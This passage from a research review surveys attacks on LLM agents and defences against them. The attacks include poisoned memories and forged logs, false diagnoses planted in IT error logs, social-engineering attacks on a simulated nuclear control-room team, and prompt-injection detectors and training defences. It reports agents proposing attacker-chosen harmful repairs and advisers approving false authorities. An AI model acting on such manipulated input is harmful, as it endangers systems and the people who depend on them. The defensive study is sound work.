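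In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check the solutions before solving it themselves. On competition maths, most of the downloadable models lost 10–20 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows results on ten problems from a 2024 contest, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
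|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% |

Across four such contests, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score by at most about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most 4. Newer commercial models may be even less sensitive. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, the weaker models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than their attempts from scratch were, so the models weren't only copying the wrong answer.

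Telling the downloadable models that the earlier solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. A record of four lost packets gives a scheduler a similar signal, which may not be enough on its own for a small model to recover. However, a one-line log entry should mislead less than a page of flawed reasoning, and this study didn't test scheduling.

GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate from round to round as it revised its own answers. Taking a majority vote over separate attempts raised its accuracy, presumably because a mistake in one attempt couldn't influence the others.

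Feedback works better when something other than the model judges the outcome. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave three agents a memory of past tasks and varied the rule for what went into it. One agent planned a car's path from recorded driving data, another answered questions about health records, and the third classified network attacks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model.

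| New results that entered the memory | Driving | Health records | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 16.9% | 60.3% |
| All | 32.5% | 13.0% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 37.0% | 31.4% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 50.9% | 38.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent did worse when it stored every response because it tended to repeat what it had done in similar situations, including its errors. The memory paired each task with the agent's response but without a score, so nothing in it distinguished bad decisions from good ones. When the agent stored only responses that matched the correct answer, this tendency to repeat them helped. Few operators have the correct answer to every past decision, but many can measure the result, such as how many packets arrived.

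Deleting old records from an agent's memory can also do harm if a poor judge chooses them. When a language model decided which old records had been unhelpful, deleting them lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

### Lessons that outlive their deletion

Some agents also write general lessons from their logs, such as "avoid sensor A in the afternoon". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a wrong lesson may not remove its influence. The log still contains the actions the agent took because of that lesson, and the agent may infer the lesson from them again. They call this "error reproduction". They found associations between older and newer lessons that fit this account, but these don't prove that one caused the other.

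Their evidence that stored lessons can do harm is stronger, though the effect varied by model. They compared agents that discarded each lesson after one task with agents that kept it. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded lessons and 26.7% when it kept them, slightly below the 29.3% of a basic agent without this kind of memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost only 3.3 points by keeping lessons, and it did far better than the basic agent either way.

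### When the attacker writes the outcome

All of these errors were accidental. An attacker who can forge outcomes can turn a log that corrects errors into one that misleads. For example, a scheduler might prefer the sensor with the lowest average loss in its log.

| Sensor | True losses in the log | Average | Average after one forged record for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 6 (the forged loss is 21) |
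| C | 4, 6 | 5 | 5 |

One false record makes C look better than A. Two more normal visits to A, losing one packet each, would bring its average down to 4.3 and reverse the mistake. But the scheduler now avoids A, so it never logs the visits that would correct the average. Occasional random choices would break this loop. Emami's original scheduler makes such choices, mostly early in a run.

The effect also depends on how long a record stays in the prompt. In Homaei's swarm, the prompt included only the model's last five decisions, so a single forged record would drop out after five steps. This may help explain why the forged record did no measurable harm. A scheduler that keeps records for months, or summarises them into lessons, wouldn't have that protection.

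*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack of this kind on a coding assistant. The attacker, a user of the assistant, reports false failures for secure software libraries and false successes for a malicious one, and the assistant starts recommending the malicious one to other users. The paper suggests checking whether a single source accounts for most of a tool's bad results.

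Few experiments have directly tested forged outcomes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks rarely target the stage where an agent evaluates its own output, although that evaluation feeds into its next decision.

### Misleading IT agents through error logs

Contamination can also cause lasting changes to the system itself. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that run IT systems. When something goes wrong, these agents read logs and performance data to find the cause, then propose or carry out a repair.

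The attacker in this study is an outsider who can use only the system's public website or interface. Servers often log failed requests along with text the sender supplied, so the attacker sends requests that are bound to fail. In that text, the attacker gives a plausible but false explanation of the errors and suggests a repair that would weaken security. Many failed requests can also set off the alert that makes the agent investigate.

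Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs five times, for a total of 180 trials. The repairs were installing software from a malicious source, returning to an old version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of trials. The lowest rate was 82.2%, for a more elaborate agent running GPT-4.1.

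The attack depended on looking like a diagnosis. When the researchers delivered similar harmful repairs by the same route but introduced them with ten standard prompt-injection phrases, none succeeded, even against the easiest target. The agent called the text malicious in just over half of these runs and mostly ignored it in the rest. This is strong evidence that resisting obvious injected commands doesn't protect an agent from false explanations.

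The 90% figure has several limits. A language model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, although a manual check of 20 runs found no mistakes. The trials measured what the agents proposed, not whether an attacker then broke in. Pasquini and colleagues first released the study in August 2025, and the two models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now well behind current ones. GPT-4.1 was already somewhat more resistant than GPT-4o.

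The format of the telemetry also affected how often attacks succeeded. In the hotel-booking application, the attacker's text could appear only inside web addresses, which garbled it, and 82% of attacks succeeded. The rate was 97% for a social network that logged more of the text.

The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and added it to its explanation. A person who checked that detail would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the explanation. The harm also outlasts the log entry, because deleting the entry doesn't reinstall the safe version of a program.

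An operator who finds such a repair has to work out where the diagnosis went wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that divides diagnosis into four logged stages, so engineers can identify the faulty stage and rerun the process from there.

### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured breaches of safety limits in a simulated nuclear power plant. Five agents, all using the same language model, run the plant: a senior operator in command, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. An attacker can send them messages through four channels, posing as an outside body, as management or maintenance staff, as a supplier, or as a supporting software agent that the team consults.

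The attacker has up to ten turns and gets a short summary of the effect after each one. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core and containing radioactivity. The attack succeeds and the run ends if any function goes from "intact" or "degraded" to "lost", so no language model has to judge whether harm occurred.

Lee and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the paired replay, they sent the same 149 recorded attack sessions to each of four models. In the full grid, another language model wrote new attacks against two of those models in response to what each team did. The full grid had 574 sessions per model.

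| Model running the team | Function lost, recorded attacks | Function lost, new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4% | Not tested |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | Not tested |

The new attacks probably did better partly because the attacker could adapt, whereas a recorded message may make little sense if the new team responded differently to the message before it. The selection of recordings probably also lowered their success rate. They came only from sessions with at least three attacker turns, which would have excluded many of the quickest successes, since nearly all breaches happened within the first three turns.

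Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate against recorded attacks but the higher rate of the two models against new ones, so neither column alone supports a safety ranking. The results for new attacks are more relevant to an operator who expects a persistent attacker.

### Do the models have different weaknesses?

Of the 149 recorded sessions, 50 defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap and suggest that a panel of different models, any of which could veto an action, might be much safer.

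Chance could explain the same result. If each model failed at random at its own rate, we would expect about 55 sessions to defeat at least one model and 0.02 to defeat all four, which is close to the observed 50 and zero. Thirteen sessions defeated more than one model, slightly more than the nine or so expected by chance.

Each model had only one run with a single random seed, so the data can't show how much of the apparent difference between models is luck. Repeating the replay with the same model would help to answer this. If the model lost different sessions each time, much of the difference would be luck.

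### Why the same guardrails had different effects

The full grid also included sessions with ten optional guardrails turned on together, such as a two-person check, a check on message signatures and a requirement to cite a procedure. With them on, the share of sessions in which GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function fell from 27.1% to 20.2%, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 36.4% to 38.5%. Each figure comes from fewer than 300 sessions, so the rise could easily be due to chance, but the guardrails had no clear benefit for Claude.

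Across eight configurations, each with 72 sessions per model, the two models differed most when the plant started in normal operation with the guardrails and the safety adviser active. GPT-5.4 mini lost a function in 1.4% of those sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43.1%. Lee and colleagues caution that this result needs repeating.

One of their two explanations is that the guardrails respond to structured output, such as a formal request for an action, while Claude more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose. They call this plausible but don't test it, and it is hard to reconcile with a simulator that classifies every action affecting the plant.

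The other explanation has more support. The safety adviser runs on the same model as the operators, and in the logs Claude's adviser approved many requests from false authorities that GPT's adviser rejected. An adviser that accepts the same false manager as the operators adds little protection, as does a power grid gate that uses the same false telemetry as the model.

Even for one model, the adviser's effect depended on the situation. In normal operation with guardrails on, adding an adviser cut GPT-5.4 mini's losses from 20.8% to 1.4%. During a simulated coolant leak with guardrails off, adding one raised its losses from 23.6% to 40.3%.

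### What the simulator leaves out

The plant is an abstract text simulation with 14 continuous variables and doesn't reproduce a reactor's physics. Lee and colleagues present the results as evidence about how a team of agents behaves under attack, and the percentages don't measure the chance of an accident at a real plant. All four models are also smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

The attack's contribution is harder to measure in the leak scenario because the leak by itself degrades a safety function, and the team has to respond correctly to keep it. Lee and colleagues define spontaneous failures separately from attacks but don't report how often a team loses a function without an attack, so some losses in this scenario may be ordinary operating mistakes.

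The benchmark's main measure also covers only one kind of degradation. A team that shut the plant down at every suspicious message could score perfectly while producing no power. Because a run ends at the first lost function, the results don't show whether false messages would have kept affecting later decisions.

Most of the attacks rely on social pressure rather than on setting up a pattern for the model to complete. Pretending to have authority succeeded in 37.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4 mini and 54.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5, while inventing an emergency succeeded in 18.9% and 34.5%. Attempts to extract or exploit hidden instructions succeeded in about 10% of sessions against each model.

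Gradual escalation, with rates of 29.2% and 50.3%, comes closest to a template-completion attack because it builds a history in which the harmful request looks like the next step. However, the attackers couldn't alter the plant's readings, so the operators always had true measurements to compare with a false message.

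## Which defences stop these attacks?

In the control-room simulation, attackers could not reach some of the data. Operators of real systems can impose the same limit by controlling who writes each part of the prompt. If false text still gets in, operators can screen it, use a model trained to resist it, or check the model's decision before any equipment moves.

### Protecting the text before it reaches the model

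Demonstrations are the easiest part of a prompt to protect because they rarely need to change. An engineer can check them against the scheduling rules and then sign them with a private key, which produces a short code from the text. Whenever the scheduler's software builds a prompt, it uses the matching public key to check the code against the stored demonstrations. The check fails if an intruder has changed even one character.

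The signature should cover the whole set of examples, in order, along with a version number. If the engineer signs each example separately, an intruder can keep only the genuine examples that choose sensor C, and their signatures will still be valid. This one-sided selection could be harmful, as the identical labels were in *In-Context Fixation*.

Other parts of the prompt change constantly and need different protection.

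| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a fixed set of demonstrations | Added, altered or selectively deleted examples | Engineers must review and re-sign every change | A stolen key, or a bad example that an engineer approved |
| Record the source and time of every item | Text from one source that poses as text from another | Changes to every program that handles the text | A trusted source that sends false data |
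| Accept telemetry only as typed values within physical limits | Planted instructions, forged turns and impossible readings | The model loses free text such as alarm descriptions | A false reading within the limits |
| Restrict who can write to logs and memory | Forged outcomes and false past decisions | The model learns less from experience | Outside text that an authorised program copies into the log |

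Number-only fields block planted instructions more reliably than token escaping does, because they cannot contain a sentence. Software can also check how readings change. In Homaei's simulated swarm, a sensor's queue shrinks only when a drone visits, so a reported drop from 45 to 15 without a visit must be false. An attacker could evade this check by understating the queue's growth slightly at each step. Range checks would also miss Xia's attack on the power feeder, because it changed the reported voltages only slightly.

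Records of origin also help clean up after an attack. Suppose a scheduler wrote the lesson "avoid sensor A" from log entries 12 and 15, and entry 12 turns out to be forged. If the lesson links to those entries, software can find and remove it. The software also has to mark the decisions that followed from the lesson, or the model may infer the same lesson again from its own behaviour.

Restricting write access wouldn't have stopped Pasquini's attack on IT agents, because the web server was authorised to write to the error log and copied the attacker's text into it. The operator would also have to remove outsiders' text from the log or give the model only error codes.

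### A signed reading can still be false

A device can sign its telemetry so that the receiver can check which device sent a reading and whether anyone changed it on the way. A counter in the signed message lets the receiver detect replayed readings. An attacker on the radio link doesn't have the device's key, so they can't forge, alter or replay readings without being detected.

A valid signature doesn't show that a reading is true. If someone holds a bag of ice against a thermometer, it measures 2°C and signs 2°C. Someone who takes over a sensor's software can make it sign any number. If the attacker in Xia's study had hacked the solar units themselves, every false reading would have carried a valid signature. Catching these false readings takes evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as data from the separate smart meters in that study.

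The operator also has to decide what the scheduler does when a report fails verification. Reusing old reports, as Homaei's swarm did, can lose more packets than having no defence. The scheduler could instead treat the queue as unknown and schedule a visit to the sensor after a fixed time, but an attacker could then force extra visits by corrupting reports.

### Can a detector find planted text?

A detector is a small classifier that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. It needs no changes to the main model, which makes it one of the easiest defences to add.

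Liu (2026, *Passing the Test You Trained On*) tested 15 detectors on text that an agent would read. The harmless text came from replaying the correct tool calls in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and the customer service simulation τ-bench. Liu then planted instructions in the same data and replayed the calls. A third benchmark, BIPIA, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

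Each detector scores the text, and the operator chooses the score at which to block it. Liu set this threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless text in each benchmark. The table shows the share of planted instructions that five of the detectors caught.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
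| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard had the best BIPIA score of the 15 defences but missed almost every AgentDojo injection. With its default threshold instead, it caught many more but also flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, enough to stop about 60% of tasks. One flagged output said only that a password had been updated.

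The differences seem to depend on the form of the training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than the other nine (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs's training data had no exact overlap with the benchmarks but consisted of documents and tool results with planted instructions. An operator should therefore test a detector on the plant's own telemetry before relying on published scores.

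Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high for a scheduler. A scheduler that acts every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, so screening one report per decision would produce about 173 false alarms daily. Horizon-Labs came closer to an acceptable rate, flagging none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of those from τ-bench at its default threshold.

Liu used fixed attacks and expects that an attacker who adapts to a detector would do better. The tests also covered only planted instructions, so even Horizon-Labs's 100% is not evidence of protection against false schedules or false queue lengths.

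### Removing instructions from the data

A filter can remove the suspicious part of a text and pass on the rest. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to do this in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025). The model reads the user's request along with the data, so it can keep a to-do list that the request needs and delete an unrelated instruction.

Across three benchmarks, DataFilter cut the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2% and lowered performance on normal tasks by about 1%. These tests left out attacks that use an algorithm to search for the best wording.

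DataFilter's design assumes that every injection contains an imperative sentence. Neither a queue length of 3 nor a demonstration that sends the drone to sensor Z contains one, so DataFilter would probably not remove them.

### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

Some systems instead prevent untrusted data from adding steps to a plan. A planning model receives only the operator's request and writes the full list of steps. Ordinary software then carries them out, filling in values from tools. For a drone, the steps might be to read the sensors' queue lengths, score each sensor and visit the one with the highest score. A planted instruction to open a valve has no effect because the plan has no step for opening valves. But a false queue length can still change which sensor the drone visits.

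This separation works badly when the right steps depend on what the system finds along the way. CaMeL, a strict version, left agents unable to finish most normal tasks in Zhang's benchmark. Wang and colleagues' survey compared eight defences on tasks of this kind and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Defences that control the agent's actions use up to three times as much computation, and some kept the agent safe by refusing tasks early. A scheduler that has to answer every few seconds may not have time for the extra computation.

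### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to resist these attacks. In a method called SecAlign, each training example contains a request, data with a planted instruction, a good answer that follows the request and a bad answer that follows the planted instruction. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a flaw in how SecAlign measures progress. In simplified form, its training objective is

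gap = log P(good answer) − log P(bad answer)

margin = 0.1 × (trained model's gap − original model's gap)

loss = −log σ(margin)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each example pushes on the model with a strength of 1 − σ(margin), so the push fades as the margin grows. SecAlign measures both gaps on the attacked text. But the original model often obeys injections, so its gap there is low and the trained model can beat it without becoming secure. SecPO measures the original model's gap on the clean text instead.

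Suppose the original model's gap is 10 on the clean text and −20 on the attacked text, and training has so far raised the gap on the attacked text to 10.

| Method | Original model's gap | Margin | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign | −20 | 3 | 0.05 |
| SecPO | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

SecAlign has almost stopped learning from this example, while SecPO still pushes ten times as hard.

Chen and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, another language model tried 240 versions of the planted instruction, and the most effective one went into the training set. They reused this set to train Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and then attacked it on AgentDojo.

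| Attack | No defence | SecAlign | SecPO with stronger training attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Up to 800 attempts per case, improved after each result | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

SecAlign looks nearly as good as SecPO against fixed attacks, but it gave almost no protection against an attacker who kept trying. The 8.8% is imprecise because it comes from only seven successes in 80 cases, but the difference is far too large to be chance. On a separate test, the stronger training attacks cut the attack success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new objective cut it further to 13.3%. The model did about as well as before on normal tasks.

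The remaining successful attacks often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. The successful AgentDojo attacks cost a median of $13.20 to find, which wouldn't deter a serious attacker targeting a power grid.

SecPO also needs software to label untrusted text, and this is a problem for demonstrations. If the scheduler puts demonstrations in the trusted part of the prompt, the training does not protect against a false one. If it labels them untrusted, the model may learn less from the good ones, since their purpose is to influence its decisions. Chen and colleagues say more research is needed on misleading information that contains no instructions, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install the attacker's software.

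### What does a model lose by ignoring text?

Real logs and manuals contain many sentences that look like instructions. An alarm might read "Stop pump 2 before opening the valve", and a model that ignores such sentences to guard against attacks could miss a genuine warning.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a test that distinguishes models that ignore an inserted sentence from models that handle it correctly. In one case, a model must list the universities named in a document where someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the question answers "California". A model that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. An ordinary attack test would count the last two models as equally secure.

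In the table below, security is the share of cases in which the model didn't obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which the model didn't ignore the text.

| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |

None of the 48 configurations tested scored highly on both security and fidelity. Letting models reason for longer made them more secure, with little effect on fidelity. SecPO wasn't among the defences tested, but its training data also rewards answers that omit the planted text, so it may have the same weakness.

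The tradeoff can be reduced somewhat. Hermon and colleagues gave a smaller SecAlign model further training that ranked handling the inserted text as data first, ignoring it second and obeying it last. On an editing task left out of this training, the model ignored the inserted text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it in less than 1%. These tests used fixed attacks, so the gain might shrink against an attacker who adapts.

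When a system can't tell whether a sentence is hostile, the best choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Filtering it out is better when

probability that it is hostile > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

where C_fid is the cost of losing a genuine sentence and C_sec is the cost of obeying a hostile one. If obeying a false order to the pump would cost nine times as much as missing a real warning, the system should filter anything with more than a 10% chance of being hostile. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. A chatbot's developer can't set this threshold for a power plant, because only the plant's operator knows the costs.

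### Defences made for poisoned demonstrations

Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, designed a defence for demonstrations that hide a trigger. They assume that the model learns both the normal task and the attacker's hidden rule from the prompt, and that the two compete. Under their assumptions,

P(attack succeeds) ≤ 1 / (1 + R)

where R is the weight the model gives to the normal task divided by the weight it gives to the hidden rule. Each added clean demonstration multiplies R by how much better the normal task explains that demonstration.

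Suppose R starts at 1/9, so the limit on the attack's success is 90%. Six clean demonstrations that each double R raise it to about 7.1 and lower the limit to 12%. But an example that fits both rules equally well leaves R unchanged, which may explain why extra clean demonstrations did so little against the contextual backdoor on robots.

ICLShield therefore picks half of its clean examples for their similarity to the poisoned demonstrations, since these may contain something close to the trigger, and the other half because the model already answers them correctly with high confidence. On open models, this cut the attack success rate by an average of 29 percentage points, but results varied widely. An attack on Llama-3-8B's maths reasoning still succeeded 64.3% of the time, down from 98.3%, and the defence lowered one large model's accuracy on film reviews from 87.6% to 68.6%. On GPT-4o, the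 newest closed model tested, the film-review attack succeeded only 7.2% of the time even without the defence. All of these models are now out of date.

ICLShield also needs examples known to be clean. An operator who has them could use only those, which would remove the poison completely. The method makes more sense when the untrusted examples contain information the clean ones lack, such as the results of today's flight.

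*Critical-CoT* (2026) trains the model to look for malicious reasoning steps in demonstrations before using them. This suits attacks like BadChain, which put false reasoning in the demonstrations, but a bad schedule may come with no reasoning to inspect. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* uses a safe example to counter harmful requests. A scheduler would instead need an example of a good schedule, which an engineer could include in the signed set.

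### After the model: the simplex architecture

Control engineers often have to use a capable controller that they can't prove safe. In the simplex architecture, they pair it with a simple controller that they can verify, and a monitor switches control between the two. The language model would be the unproven controller here. The monitor is a gate that blocks bad commands and also replaces them with safe ones.

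The monitor uses a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine within its limits. It lets each of the model's commands through only if it predicts that the next state will be recoverable. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while the machine is still in a recoverable state. As long as the machine starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are right, no command from the model can push it past a limit.

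Suppose a delivery vehicle travels at 8 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 8 metres to stop. A monitor that can override the model checks the distance to obstacles twice a second, and the vehicle covers 4 metres between checks. If an obstacle is 15 metres away and the model commands the vehicle to keep going, 11 metres will remain at the next check, which is enough to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the obstacle is 11 metres away, only 7 would remain, so the monitor brakes immediately and the vehicle stops with 3 metres to spare. The monitor does this whether a false demonstration, a forged turn or an ordinary error led to the model's command.

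The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's own data. If the road is wet and the brakes are only half as strong, the vehicle needs 16 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. A false distance reading has the same effect. Engineers also have to work out which states each machine can recover from, which is much easier for a braking vehicle than for a national grid. If their estimates are conservative, the simple controller will take over more often than necessary.

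### A safe schedule can still waste resources

A safety monitor, like a rule-based verifier that blocks only dangerous actions, would miss an attack that only makes the drone perform badly. Every sensor is safe to visit, so the drone could repeatedly choose the worst one without breaking a safety limit. To prevent this, the monitor would also have to measure performance.

One option limits the damage without having to detect the attack. The software could add up how much worse the model's choices are than those of a simple scheduling rule, and switch to the rule once the total reaches a fixed limit. If each bad choice adds one point and the limit is three points per 20 steps, an attacker can cause at most three bad choices before the switch. However, a low limit would also stop the model from accepting a short-term loss for a better result later.

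Falling back to a fixed rule can increase the damage from false telemetry. In Homaei's simulations, a fixed rule lost far more packets under attack than the language model did, so switching to the rule would probably have increased the losses. A fallback for this attack should depend on something the attacker can't change, such as the time since each sensor's last visit.

Adding more checks doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Ten guardrails in the simulated control room had no clear benefit for Claude Haiku 4.5.

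### What official guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners takes a firm line on safety. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't set out specific defences against prompt injection. Several of its recommendations would still limit these attacks:

- Send data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving that system standing access back in. A planted instruction then can't operate a pump directly, although a person might still act on the model's bad advice.
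- Limit active control by AI unless a person is involved in the decision.
- Set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. This resembles the simplex idea, and because the thresholds cover performance as well as safety, it could also catch a wasteful schedule.
- Train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.
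- Log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity of its own, so that investigators can trace its decisions.

Human approval suits a decision that takes minutes, such as raising a solar export cap, but nobody could properly review 17,280 drone visits a day. A reviewer who sees only the model's telemetry would be fooled by the same false reading that fooled the model. CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

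On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance on AI agents with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The announcement warns that agents may gain more access than they should have, behave in unexpected ways and leave it unclear who is accountable. According to the US National Security Agency's summary (NSA, 2026), the guidance covers critical infrastructure and the risks that agents inherit from language models.
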